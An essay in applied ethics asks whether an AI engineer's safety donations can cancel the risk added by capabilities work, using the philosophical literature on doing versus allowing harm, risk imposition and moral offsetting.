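# Doing, Allowing, and Whether Donations to AI Safety Can Cancel AI Risk

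## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence, or pay the companies that build it, also give money to reduce its dangers. Philosophers call it *offsetting* when someone pairs an act that adds harm or risk with another that removes at least as much, to make the pair acceptable. The familiar example is an air passenger who pays for tree planting. Philosophers disagree about whether offsetting ever works, and much of the disagreement comes from an older question, whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

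A hypothetical engineer at an AI company does work that each year raises the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by one in a million. Each year the engineer also donates to AI safety, which lowers that chance by the same amount. Nobody could measure either number in real life, but fixing them here leaves only the moral question. The catastrophe in this example would kill everybody. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to roughly 8,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), which the work adds each year and the donation removes. The question is whether the engineer has wronged anyone.

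### Speeding up AI and paying for safety

The engineer's work is a form of *capabilities acceleration*, which is anything that makes more powerful AI arrive sooner, including research, investment in a developer and revenue for one. The main reason to think acceleration adds risk is that methods for controlling AI systems and laws to govern them take years to develop, so fewer will be ready if the systems arrive earlier. In a survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

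Many people in the engineer's position have asked for a way to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They want the US government to support work with other countries on the techniques and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who gave the number of signatures as 1,324, attributed their concern to competitive pressure combined with the automation of AI research itself. Making this request falls short of admitting that one's own work does harm, but it makes little sense unless speed is at least sometimes dangerous.

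Some people deny that acceleration adds risk worth worrying about. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry, against 11 per cent for malicious use, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9 per cent the reverse. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the team surveyed researchers in the summer of 2024, before much of the recent progress, and a researcher whose main worry is misinformation may still put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent. The Trump administration has a different objection. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), it sees slowing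 down as a threat of its own because China would not pause. If that is right, the engineer's work may even lower the risk, leaving nothing for donations to offset.

A *safety donation* is money for work meant to lower the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. It might pay for research on keeping AI systems under human control, outside tests of new models, or policy work. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, does policy work such as its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, described in Axios' *First look* (2026). The way a donation lowers the risk may matter as much as the size of the reduction. A new control method could make the system that the engineer helped to build safe, whereas a successful policy campaign might slow down a different company and leave the engineer's system as dangerous as before.

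### Doing harm, allowing it and imposing risk

Someone who pushes a swimmer's head under water *does* harm, while someone who watches a stranger drown and could have helped *allows* it. In common-sense morality, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, though philosophers dispute why and by how much.

They also dispute where the line between doing and allowing harm falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* goes through the main proposals, and some of its examples rule out easy excuses for the engineer. A driver who fatally hits a pedestrian without noticing has killed someone, so it does not help that the engineer never intended a catastrophe. A poisoner whose small doses had a 20 per cent chance of failing has also killed if the victim dies, so it does not help that the outcome was uncertain. It also does not help that somebody else would have taken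 the job. In an example from the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death is still the killer, even though a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed at home with a sore throat.

It is less clear what kind of contribution the engineer makes. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that people do harm when they start a harmful sequence of events or keep one going, and allow harm when they remove a barrier to it or fail to step in. An engineer who joins an industry that is already advancing quickly does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, notes that Foot's theory leaves out people who make an existing harm worse, and suggests extending it to count them as doing harm. That seems the natural way to classify the engineer, although others will decide whether to release and use what the engineer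 builds.

A *constraint* is a moral rule against a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) explain in *Deontological ethics* that some philosophers think constraints are absolute, while others would override them, especially when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. The engineer cannot easily claim this exception, because the work itself averts no catastrophe and the engineer could donate without doing the work.

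*Risk imposition* means acting in a way that raises other people's chance of suffering harm. Everyone does it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of driving to work, which imposes risk because the brakes might fail. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, describe imposing risk as worsening someone's *prospect*, meaning the person's overall chances of good and bad outcomes before anyone knows what will happen.

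To judge whether the engineer makes things worse, we need a *baseline*, a situation to compare the engineer's conduct with. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10 per cent if the engineer neither worked on AI nor donated anything. (Ten per cent is the lowest estimate from leading AI researchers that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.) The engineer then has four options.

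| What the engineer does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither works on AI nor donates | 10% |
| Works on AI, gives nothing | 10.0001% |
| Donates, works elsewhere | 9.9999% |
| Works on AI and donates | 10% |

An engineer who does both makes nobody's prospects worse than if they had done neither, but adds a one-in-a-million risk for everyone alive compared with donating and working elsewhere. Both comparisons are correct, and much of the disagreement about offsetting is over which to use.

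### What a donation might cancel

Barry and Cullity (2021) ask whether a pair of acts can be permissible when one imposes a risk that would be excessive on its own and the other reduces risk by a corresponding amount. Apparently, only some such pairs are permissible.

It helps to know what "cancel" could mean. Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting*, starts from a man called Jeff, who eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities because he has worked out that this prevents as much harm as his diet causes. Call the bad act B and the good act G. Foerster defines two things that Jeff might achieve:

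- *Wrongness offsetting*: doing B alone would be wrong, but doing both B and G is permissible.
- *Blameworthiness offsetting*: doing B alone would make the agent a morally worse person than doing neither, but doing both B and G would not.

An engineer who hopes for wrongness offsetting wants the donation to make the job permissible. Blameworthiness offsetting is a more modest hope, since the engineer can admit the job is wrong and still expect to be no worse a person overall. The people the work endangers have more reason to care about wrongness. Foerster also allows for partial success, in which the donation makes the work less wrong but still impermissible.

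These definitions are too broad, so Foerster adds three conditions. The harm condition is that B still does harm when the agent also does G. This excludes the case of a parent who drops a child off at soccer practice and later picks her up. Leaving her there would be wrong, but picking her up is hardly a moral offset. The avoidability condition is that the agent could have done G without B. This excludes the case of a rescuer who can reach five people in danger only by stepping on the foot of someone blocking the path. The motivation condition is that the agent does G to offset B.

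The engineer gives in order to offset, so the motivation condition holds. The avoidability condition also holds if the engineer could have earned the money elsewhere. If the engineer could make the donation only with an AI company's salary, the case becomes more like the rescuer's.

The harm condition fits the engineer's case poorly. Foerster counts an event as harmful if it makes things go worse for someone than they would have gone without it. But the engineer donates only because of the job, so without the job there would be no donation and everyone would face the same 10 per cent risk. By this test the work harms nobody, at least in terms of risk. Jeff's eating meat still counts as harmful, because the animals he helps are different from the animals he eats. For harmless wrongs, such as secretly breaking a promise, Foerster mentions a substitute condition, which is that B must go against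 a duty that carries some weight, even when the agent also does G. The engineer's work meets that condition if people have a duty not to add to each other's risks, and it seems the better condition to use for AI.

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson sort offsets by what they do for the victim. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. He could prevent the harm by catching the brick, or let it land and compensate her by paying her hospital bills. He could instead give to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, or to UNICEF, but Gemma would get nothing from either. The engineer's donation fits none of these exactly. It helps protect the people the engineer's work endangers from the same danger, but it may do nothing to prevent the harm from that work itself.

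### The argument against cancelling

The case against the engineer runs as follows.

1. The engineer's work causes a risk of harm to other people.
2. The donation only aids those people.
3. Aid does not justify causing harm of the same size.
4. So the donation does not cancel the wrong of the work.

The argument assumes that the work would be wrong without the donation. Someone who thinks a one-in-a-million risk is as acceptable as the risk of commuting by car will see nothing for the donation to cancel, although a commute does not endanger eight billion people at once.

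Premise 1 is true of the engineer by stipulation. It is much less certain for real people, whose effect on AI progress may be tiny and, if the administration's view of China is right, may even reduce the risk. Two real cases test it: a subscriber who donates a dollar for every dollar they pay an AI company, and employees of AI companies who give to safety.

Premise 2 looks plausible because the donation usually leaves the engineer's contribution to AI unchanged. Yet preventing harm from one's own earlier act seems to be more than aid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which someone has poisoned a teapot and can now either warn the one person who will drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Normally one should save the five, but here, as the philosopher Jason Hanna argues, the poisoner must warn the one. A donation that made the engineer's own system safe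 would resemble the warning, and premise 2 would be false of that donation. Deigan goes further, arguing that people may increase a harm if they also reduce that same harm by as much, even when the reduction leaves their own contribution unchanged. Deigan's example of adding and removing weights on a pain machine tests this claim, and the example of a polluter who cleans a river tests which reductions count.

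The plainest support for premise 3 is a version of the trolley problem by the philosopher Frances Kamm. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a track where five others stand. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, the bystander would be free to turn the trolley or leave it alone. Most people would say that the bystander must leave it alone. Foerster concludes that in offsetting, the reason against doing harm may be stronger than the reason to help, even when the good act and the bad act have equal consequences.

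But Premise 3 covers only harm and aid of the same size. If doing harm counts *k* times as much as allowing it, a donation that lowered the risk by *k* in a million might be enough. A case in which a driver runs over one person to save five tests how large *k* is, and a case in which someone kills one person and separately rescues two tests whether any multiple would be enough.

A separate *rights premise* is that people have a right that others not put them at risk without their consent, and that the people exposed to AI risk have not consented. If this is true, the engineer might wrong them even if the donation left everyone safer. The philosopher Warren Quinn gives a reason to take such rights seriously, arguing that a person's body is truly their own only if their say over it can override the greater needs of others.

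The factual half of the rights premise is hard to deny, since no one has asked the world's eight billion people for their consent. In the American poll behind Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the majority view was closer to an objection than to consent, though thinking AI is moving too fast is not the same as refusing one engineer's work. The moral half is more doubtful. Deigan thinks that a fully offset increase in harm stays permissible even if its victims explicitly refuse it. A game of Russian roulette with an unknowing stranger tests whether people have a right not to be put at risk, even when no harm results. The cases of a taxi driver and a surgeon concern what counts as giving consent and whether *hypothetical consent*, the agreement people would give if asked, can ever replace it.

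## Running over one person to save five: how strongly doing outweighs allowing

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot describes a driver hurrying in a jeep to rescue five people from the rising tide. The driver hears that someone else is in danger elsewhere, but there is no time to save everybody, so the driver carries on to the beach and the other person dies. Most people think that is permissible. In a second case, only the five need rescuing, but a man is trapped on the narrow, rocky road to the beach. He is in no danger unless the jeep hits him. The driver can reach the five only by running him over, and most people think the driver must stop, although the five will drown.

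Both cases involve a choice between one death and five, so the number of deaths cannot explain why the verdicts differ. Nor can the driver's intentions, since the driver does not want to kill the trapped man and would prefer a clear road. Foot's explanation is that the driver who leaves someone behind lets a fatal sequence of events continue, while the driver who runs someone over starts one. In another of Foot's examples, which is closer to the engineer's work, a manufacturer could make a substance that would save many lives, but the process would give off fumes that kill one person. Foot thinks the manufacturer must not go ahead, even though the fumes are only a side effect.

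The difference between doing and allowing harm is not enough to explain the case of the blocked road, because the driver who runs the man over also does good by rescuing five people. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, follow the philosopher Shelly Kagan in adding the Harm Benefit Asymmetry, according to which reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them, even when the harm and the benefit are the same size. This principle matters most for the engineer, because a donation is a benefit that the engineer actively provides.

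The engineer's choice is harder to defend than the driver's in one respect, because the driver cannot save the five without killing the man, whereas the engineer could donate and work somewhere else. But the man on the road gains nothing from the rescue, while the engineer's donation protects the same people the work endangers, and the work adds only a small chance of killing them. So Foot's case gives some idea of how much more harming counts than helping, but it cannot show by itself that the engineer acts wrongly.

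### Why the line might matter

Foot explains the difference by distinguishing rights against interference from rights to goods or services, such as help, which people only sometimes have. Interfering with someone usually requires more justification than withholding help. The needs of the five can therefore override the claim of the person left behind, but they cannot override the trapped man's right not to be run over.

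Foot allows an exception for people who divert a threat that already exists. We may turn a flood towards an area where fewer people will drown, but we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people. Somebody who joins an AI company to steer it towards safer designs might claim this exception, but the engineer cannot, because the engineer's work only makes the threat arrive sooner.

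Quinn argued that rights against interference should be the stronger ones because people must have a say over their own bodies. The trapped man would have no say if the driver could run him over whenever others stood to gain more than he would lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard-Snyder objects that this does not explain why we should protect people against harm done rather than harm allowed. For all Quinn shows, we could give people a say by making rights over the upper half of the body stronger than rights over the lower half.

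Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to fill this gap. In Woollard's example, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, and he will die unless he gets to hospital. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car, but then he would not reach the hospital in time. Bob may drive on. If the boulder is instead blocking Bob's road, he may not push it down the slope onto Victor. Pushing it would intrude on Victor physically. Requiring Bob to give up his car, and with it his life, would intrude on Bob by treating what belongs to him as Victor's to use. Woollard argues that people's bodies are really their own only if they have some protection against both kinds of intrusion, and that rules against doing harm and permission to allow it together provide this protection.

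On Woollard's theory, other people may object to the engineer's work because it intrudes on their lives, but they usually have no right to demand the donation. The donation may still be relevant to whether the work is permissible. Woollard describes the protection against intrusion as significant but not absolute, and accepts small intrusions, such as the vibrations in other people's eardrums when we speak. A further question is whether a risk that never leads to harm intrudes on anyone.

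### Colleagues, rivals and machines

The engineer's work harms people less directly than the jeep does. Colleagues build on it, executives decide what to release, rival companies react, and an AI system may do the final damage.

Woollard notes that we do not usually say someone has done harm if it came about wholly through another person's independent will. But a poisoner whose unsuspecting servant delivers the food still kills the person who eats it, and Elizabeth I killed Mary, Queen of Scots, through an executioner who acted on her orders. Quinn suggested a similar exception for harm that is remote from what we do and more directly due to the wrongdoing of others.

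MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that such exceptions have much moral importance. They imagine a brutal dictatorship asking an arms trader for weapons. The trader knows that the regime will use them to murder civilians, and that a competitor will make the sale if the trader refuses. It still seems that the trader should refuse, and the obvious reason is that selling would make the trader an active party to the murders. Foot similarly says that having someone killed is morally the same as killing them.

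The engineer's colleagues are much less independent than the trader's customer. They and the engineer are carrying out one plan, to build and release a system. If the system caused a catastrophe, it would be natural to say that the company did it and the engineer took part. Foot, Quinn and Woollard wrote mainly about individuals, and their theories include no method for dividing a group's act among its members. The example avoids this problem because the engineer's own contribution is stipulated to be one in a million.

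Risk that comes through rivals is harder to classify. Suppose half of the added risk comes from other companies that speed up to keep pace. The engineer did not ask them to and would rather they didn't. There is a better case for putting that half under Woollard's exception. But the arms trader example counts against excusing the engineer entirely, because the rivals' reaction is just as easy to foresee.

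It may be better to say that the engineer *enables* this part of the harm, which means removing something that would have prevented it. In an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a man jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and his enemy pulls the net away. On Foot's theory, enabling is a kind of allowing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place it between allowing and doing: people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. Acceleration is a little like pulling away the net, because it takes away time in which other people could have made AI safer. But that safety work hasn't been done yet, so acceleration is more like making the man fall before the net is up, which seems closer to doing.

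An engineer has less of an excuse when harm comes through a machine than when it comes through other people. Woollard counts it as an intrusion when people act so that their own belongings harm someone, as when a gun owner pulls the trigger. Quinn thought that a passenger who could stop a moving train, but lets it run somebody over in order to reach a destination, has killed that person, because the train acts on the passenger's behalf. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a system that had escaped its makers' control would no longer be taking them where they wanted to go. Woollard has also argued more recently that the responsibility of people who design machines depends partly on conventions that do not exist yet. It would be odd, though, for the makers of an advanced AI system to defend themselves by arguing that it has a will of its own, since their job was to shape that will.

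On balance, the risk that comes through the engineer's own company seems to be harm the engineer does, because the engineer shares in what the company does. The risk that comes through its rivals may count for somewhat less.

### Objections to the distinction

James Rachels made the best-known attack on the distinction. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Jones behaves as badly as Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If he is right, a donation that removes as much risk as the work adds fully makes up for the work.

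Foot agrees that Jones is as bad as Smith but gives a different reason. Jones had a duty to save the boy, from charity and from the special care adults owe children, and breaking that duty can be as bad as breaking the duty not to kill. It does not follow that the two duties are equally hard to override when five other lives are at stake. Quinn adds that the distinction between doing and allowing concerns what can justify an act more than how much blame an unjustified act deserves. The police need less justification than other citizens to enter someone's home, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by anyone else.

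Kagan is a critic of the distinction, but he rejects Rachels's inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that it works only if each morally relevant factor adds a fixed amount to the goodness or badness of an act. Factors might instead multiply each other, or matter only in some settings. This reply defends the distinction against the bathtub case but makes it harder to use in calculations, because doing harm might then count for much more than allowing it on Foot's road and only slightly more in the engineer's office.

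Kagan's own challenge is to find an account that draws the line between doing and allowing where people ordinarily draw it and explains why it matters. Simple tests fail, such as the test that people do a harm if it would not have happened had they never existed. Suppose a new king refuses to feed his penniless younger brother, who starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test implies that the king killed him, when he only let him die. If the test is instead whether the harm would have happened had the person acted differently, we do every harm we fail to prevent. Woollard's theory is a serious attempt to meet both parts of the challenge, though Woollard concedes that a complete theory must still explain why our bodies belong to us.

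### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen accept the distinction between doing and allowing for the sake of argument and try to show that it has absurd consequences. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so a trip that affects enough people is likely to change who is born. Some of the people born as a result will cause fatal car accidents, and others will prevent them. Over the centuries, a single trip may cause and prevent thousands of deaths.

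They compare this to rolling a pair of enchanted dice for a dollar. A low roll saves a life, and a roll of average or above kills someone. If harming is worse than failing to help, nobody should roll the dice, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of taking one. But by the same reasoning, nobody should drive to the supermarket, and the safest course is to do as little as possible.

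One way out is to ignore effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it is hard to say how unlikely an effect must be before we can ignore it. Suppose someone is about to press a button because its chance of killing one person is just low enough to disregard. If they learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people, they should reconsider. The same reply works against an engineer who says that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to worry about.

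A more promising response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Charlotte Unruh, depends on whether behaviour raises anyone's risk in advance. As far as anyone can tell, the shopper is as likely to help any given person as to harm them, so nobody's prospects get worse. But the engineer can say the same of the work and the donation taken together. Opponents of offsetting who excuse the shopper in this way must therefore explain why we cannot judge the work and the donation as a pair.

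MacAskill and Mogensen reject this way out too, using an example from Frances Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance whose on-board AI would run over a pedestrian whenever that was necessary to save a greater number of patients inside. The ambulance might improve every resident's chances of survival, since anyone might one day be a patient, but they think buying it would still be wrong. This example is less clear than the blocked road case, because a resident might reasonably prefer to live in the town with the lower death rate.

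Their own solution is to accept that we should devote our lives to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. We can then weigh the harms that such work might cause in the distant future against equally distant benefits. This would justify the engineer's safety donation, but it would justify the job only if the job itself improved the long-term future, in which case the donation would have nothing to offset.

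### How much more doing harm counts

Suppose the distinction survives these objections. On the *weighting* reading, one death we cause counts as much as *k* deaths we could prevent. The same multiple applies to risks if we follow MacAskill and Mogensen in weighting each outcome by its probability, so that a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone counts a millionth as much as killing them.

With *k* = 10, the 8,000 expected deaths that the engineer's work adds each year count as much as 80,000 that the engineer could prevent. The donation must therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by ten in a million. If $20,000 would buy a reduction of one in a million, and each further dollar did as much good as the last, the engineer would need to give $200,000 a year. The table shows what other values of *k* would require of the engineer and what they imply for the driver, who may run over one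 person to save five unless *k* is more than five.

| *k* | Risk the donation must remove | Expected deaths it prevents | Chance of catastrophe after work and donation | May the driver run over one to save five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10% | Yes |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 24,000 | 9.9998% | Yes |
| 10 | 10 in a million | 80,000 | 9.9991% | No |
| 100 | 100 in a million | 800,000 | 9.9901% | No |

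Foerster suggests, as an example, that the reason for the good act might have to be two or three times as strong as the reason against the bad one. That is too low for anyone who shares Foot's view of the blocked road. Ten may also be too low, since many people would still refuse to run the man over to save twenty people on the beach. The number presumably has some upper limit. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* treats killing one person to save billions as permissible because the benefit is so much larger than the harm. Our reactions to such cases do little to fix the number between twenty and several billion.

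On the *threshold* reading, doing harm is wrong unless the good at stake reaches some very high level, so there is no exchange rate for ordinary cases. Suppose the threshold is a million lives, and expected lives count. The engineer's donation would then have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 125 in a million, however small the risk from the work. Strangely, a billionaire might buy permission to speed up AI while an ordinary employee never could. But a threshold normally excuses harm only when the harm is necessary to achieve the good, so it could help only an engineer who needs an AI company's salary to afford the donation.

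On the *absolute* reading, no benefit is large enough to justify doing harm. Foot mentions the view that nothing could justify torture or the deliberate killing of innocent people, and Foerster notes that on Kant's theory nothing can offset the wrong of intentionally harming others. But the engineer harms nobody deliberately, so these rules do not apply. An absolutist could extend the rule to every act that might kill someone, but that would forbid driving to the supermarket, and the Paralysis Argument would apply again.

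All three readings assume that the donation has some harm to outweigh, and defenders of offsetting deny this. Deigan reports that the philosopher John Broome holds that people who fully offset their carbon emissions do no harm, and that William MacAskill says they prevent their emissions from harming anyone. The driver has no similar defence, because rescuing the five does nothing for the man under the jeep. If the engineer's work and donation together do no harm, there is no harm for *k* to multiply, and removing one in a million is enough whether *k* is ten or ten thousand. Deigan also defends some offsetting, but disputes the no-harm explanation for reasons that the pain machine illustrates.

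## Killing one person and rescuing two: whether good deeds can cancel wrongs at all

Suppose someone murders a stranger and then pays for medical treatment that saves two other people. One more person is alive than if the murderer had done neither. Nearly everyone would still say the murder was wrong.

Even someone who thinks killing is no worse than letting die can accept this verdict. Unlike Foot's driver, the murderer could have saved the others without killing anyone, so the murder achieved nothing except a death. Others would add that the murderer meant to kill, and that the victim gained nothing from the rescue.

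Only the first of these objections clearly applies to the engineer, who does not mean to kill anyone and whose donation helps the people at risk. A good deed often does seem to cancel a small everyday wrong. The philosopher Amanda Askell gives two examples in *Can we offset immorality?* (2016). Someone who takes another person's yoghurt and replaces it before the owner gets home has prevented any harm. Someone who works late and misses a friend's game, despite promising to be there, can make up for it with a dinner that the friend would rather have. In both examples the good deed benefits the person who would otherwise lose out. The murder case shows only that good deeds cannot cancel every wrong.

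### What the main moral theories imply

Foerster examines which of the main moral theories allow wrongness offsetting, in which a good act makes a wrong one permissible. Most are forms of *consequentialism*, the view that an act's rightness depends on how good its results are.

| Theory | An act is permissible if | Can a good act cancel a wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism, possibilist | it belongs to the best set of acts the agent could perform | No |
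| Act consequentialism, actualist | what would happen if the agent did it is at least as good as what would happen if not | Yes |
| Satisficing consequentialism, local | the act does enough good by itself | No |
| Satisficing consequentialism, global | the agent's acts over a whole life do enough good together | Yes |
| Rule consequentialism, compliance | it follows the rules that would do most good if people complied with them | Arguably not |
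| Rule consequentialism, acceptance | it follows the rules that would do most good if people accepted them | Perhaps |
| Kantian ethics | it treats everyone as an end, never merely as a means | No, with a possible exception for duties to help |

Possibilists and actualists disagree about the engineer. Possibilists think taking the job is wrong however much the engineer donates, because the engineer could work elsewhere and still donate, which would leave the risk lower. Actualists point out that the engineer would in fact donate nothing after turning down the job. The risk would then be the same whether or not the engineer took the job, so they think taking it is permissible.

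The global version of satisficing consequentialism gives the engineer the most leeway and is the least believable, because it implies that a doctor who has already saved enough patients for one lifetime may murder a patient.

The two versions of rule consequentialism differ because people do not always follow the rules they accept. If everyone obeyed, a rule telling AI workers to donate and leave their jobs would do more good than one letting them stay and donate. But many might ignore the stricter rule, and then the lenient one could do more good. Foerster points out that ordinary morality is also easy enough for most people to follow, and it arguably does not allow offsetting. Still, this theory at least gives a reason to treat murder differently. Most people find it easy not to murder, so letting them offset murders would not make them any more likely to comply.

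For Kant, we must always obey a perfect duty, such as the duty not to lie, but an imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others, binds us only some of the time. If someone must help either Gail or Ben, helping Gail makes it permissible not to help Ben. But it does not make it permissible to harm Ben, because helping Gail has no bearing on whether we treat Ben merely as a means. This may change when the same person receives the benefit and bears the burden. In Foerster's example, someone who does you a big favour and then makes an onerous demand of you might not be using you. The engineer's donation is a little like this, although the people it protects never asked for the favour.

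### Why not do only the good act?

Askell's essay addresses the objection that the agent could do the good act without the bad one. In the main example, eating a steak causes 10 units of expected harm to future cows, and a $50 donation to an animal charity does 50 units of good. Eating the steak and donating looks at least as good as doing neither. But donating without eating the steak would be better still, so anyone required to do the most good they can must not eat it.

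Askell has two replies. The first is that this standard also condemns the vegetarian who donates nothing, so it gives no reason to single out people who offset. The second is actualist. Suppose a teacher has papers to grade tonight, but friends want company at the cinema. Doing both would be best, but the teacher knows they would fall asleep after the film with the papers unmarked. Askell thinks the teacher should stay at home, because a plan the teacher will not carry out is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, it does not matter that the meat eater could have donated without eating the steak if they would not have done so.

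But this reasoning also excuses the murderer, if the murderer would otherwise have kept the money. Foerster notes that some philosophers reject actualism because of consequences like this. John and colleagues add that the excuse applies only to people who are nearly certain they would not do the good act later and who cannot simply do it now. The tired teacher may be in that position, but the engineer could set up a monthly donation this afternoon and resign tomorrow, and would fail to do so only because they did not want to.

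Askell also worries that offsetting could justify torture or theft at a high enough price, and suggests three things a consequentialist might say:

- The graver the wrong, the less likely it is that committing it and then compensating is the best option available.
- It would do great damage if society came to accept this way of behaving.
- People who get used to offsetting their wrongs will probably do more harm in the long run.

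Askell concludes that people may at best offset trivial wrongs, but is uneasy that all three reasons depend on how the world happens to be. The second and third reasons would not apply to a murderer who kept the crime secret and never did anything similar again.

### Whether the donor is a worse person

Even if donating to AI safety doesn't make an engineer's job permissible, it might keep the engineer from being a worse person overall. Foerster thinks it can, depending on the motive. According to the philosopher Julia Markovits, people deserve praise for an act to the extent that their reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. A safety donation is right because it protects people, so an engineer who gives only to avoid being a bad person deserves no praise that could offset the work. An engineer who gives to avoid leaving the world more dangerous deserves some, because that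 motive involves caring about the people in it.

Most donors have mixed motives, but Foerster argues that a large enough good deed can make up for them. Giving a kidney to a stranger is so admirable that even 5 per cent of the usual praise might outweigh the blame for eating meat. Foerster also describes a more modest reason for giving, *moral triaging*, in which people who know they will not meet all their obligations can start with those that achieve the most for the least effort. An engineer who finds giving much easier than resigning could donate for this reason while admitting that the job is still wrong.

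*Principles of moral accounting* (Johnson and Ahn, 2021) reports nine studies, with Americans recruited online, of how much credit people give wrongdoers for good deeds. In the first, 82 people read ten short stories about someone who did something harmful, such as dropping litter. In half of the stories, the person also did an equal amount of good, such as picking up as much litter as they had dropped. Participants rated the person from −5 (very much blamed) to 5 (very much praised). The good act greatly reduced blame, with an effect size of 1.07, but the average rating was still negative.

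In the second study, some characters did twice as much good as harm. The extra good improved their ratings only a little more (an effect size of 0.25), and the average was still slightly negative, though not by enough to rule out chance. If people ordinarily weighed good against harm at a fixed rate, the second unit of good should have improved ratings as much as the first.

The type of good deed mattered too. One character used five pounds of plastic, which can damage the oceans, and later gave $9 to charity. The 137 participants in this study generally blamed people less when the good act directly undid the harm, such as paying to remove plastic from the ocean, than when it did something similar, such as cleaning up oil spills. There was no clear difference in blame between similar acts and unrelated ones, such as volunteering on election day. By this standard, an engineer would get the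 most credit for making their own company's system safe. In another study, participants gave more credit to people who felt guilt or shame, which fits Foerster's view that motives matter.

These experiments measure blame, and people can blame someone for a permissible act. The harms, which ranged from litter to fraud and racial discrimination, were also far smaller than murder. *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) reports a survey that asked a few hundred psychology students how many lives a murderer would have to save, each time at the risk of their own, to be forgiven. The median answer was 25, so paying to save two would fall far short. Even 25 rescues would earn only forgiveness, which implies that the murder was still wrong, since a permissible act needs no forgiveness.

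Some people seem to reject any exchange rate between harms and benefits. Rozin and Royzman asked 14 students to imagine a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. None would press it, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their mind. The sample was tiny, and giving people pleasure is less urgent than saving their lives.

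### From a holiday flight to arson

John and colleagues argue that the natural compromise, on which good deeds can cancel small wrongs but not grave ones, is unstable. They compare Nikita, who flies from London to Thailand for a holiday and pays for trees to absorb the carbon, with Marvin, who burns down a house for pleasure with a family of six inside, then gives a fire-safety charity enough money to prevent at least as many similar deaths. Nikita's good deed seems to cancel the wrong, while Marvin's plainly does not. Yet the weather is chaotic, so emitting carbon in one place and absorbing it in another changes which people storms and droughts will kill. Like Marvin, Nikita leaves some people worse off and benefits others.

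Their argument is that the following five claims cannot all be true:

1. *Minimal Offsetting*: at least one wrong becomes permissible if the agent also prevents similar harm to other people.
2. *No Extreme Offsets*: some wrongs are so serious that no good act could make them permissible.
3. *Non-Arbitrariness*: if a good act can cancel one wrong, then some good act, perhaps a bigger one, can cancel a wrong that is only negligibly worse.
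4. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as seriously wrong as B, and B as C, then A is at least as seriously wrong as C.
5. *Deontic Density*: wrongs form a smooth series, with no large gaps in seriousness.

These claims conflict. If a good act can cancel one wrong, then by the third claim some good act can also cancel a very slightly worse one. Repeating this step enough times leads from a wrong that can be cancelled to Marvin's arson. It follows that some good act can cancel the arson, which contradicts the second claim.

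The paper's formal version of Deontic Density is slightly too weak for this proof, because it requires only that between any two wrongs of noticeably different seriousness there is a third. Suppose seriousness could take any value below 1 or above 2, but nothing from 1 to 2. There would always be a third wrong between any two, yet no series of tiny steps would cross the gap. John and colleagues have a better argument that such a series exists. Their series begins with a paper cut and continues through acts with a gradually rising chance of killing someone. An act with a 41 per cent chance of being a murder is surely only a little worse than one with a 40 per cent chance.

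This series is also a problem for anyone who treats intentional killing as a separate class of wrong, far worse than any other, because risky acts fall between the classes. They could avoid the problem only by claiming that, at some exact probability, a tiny increase in risk makes an act far more wrong.

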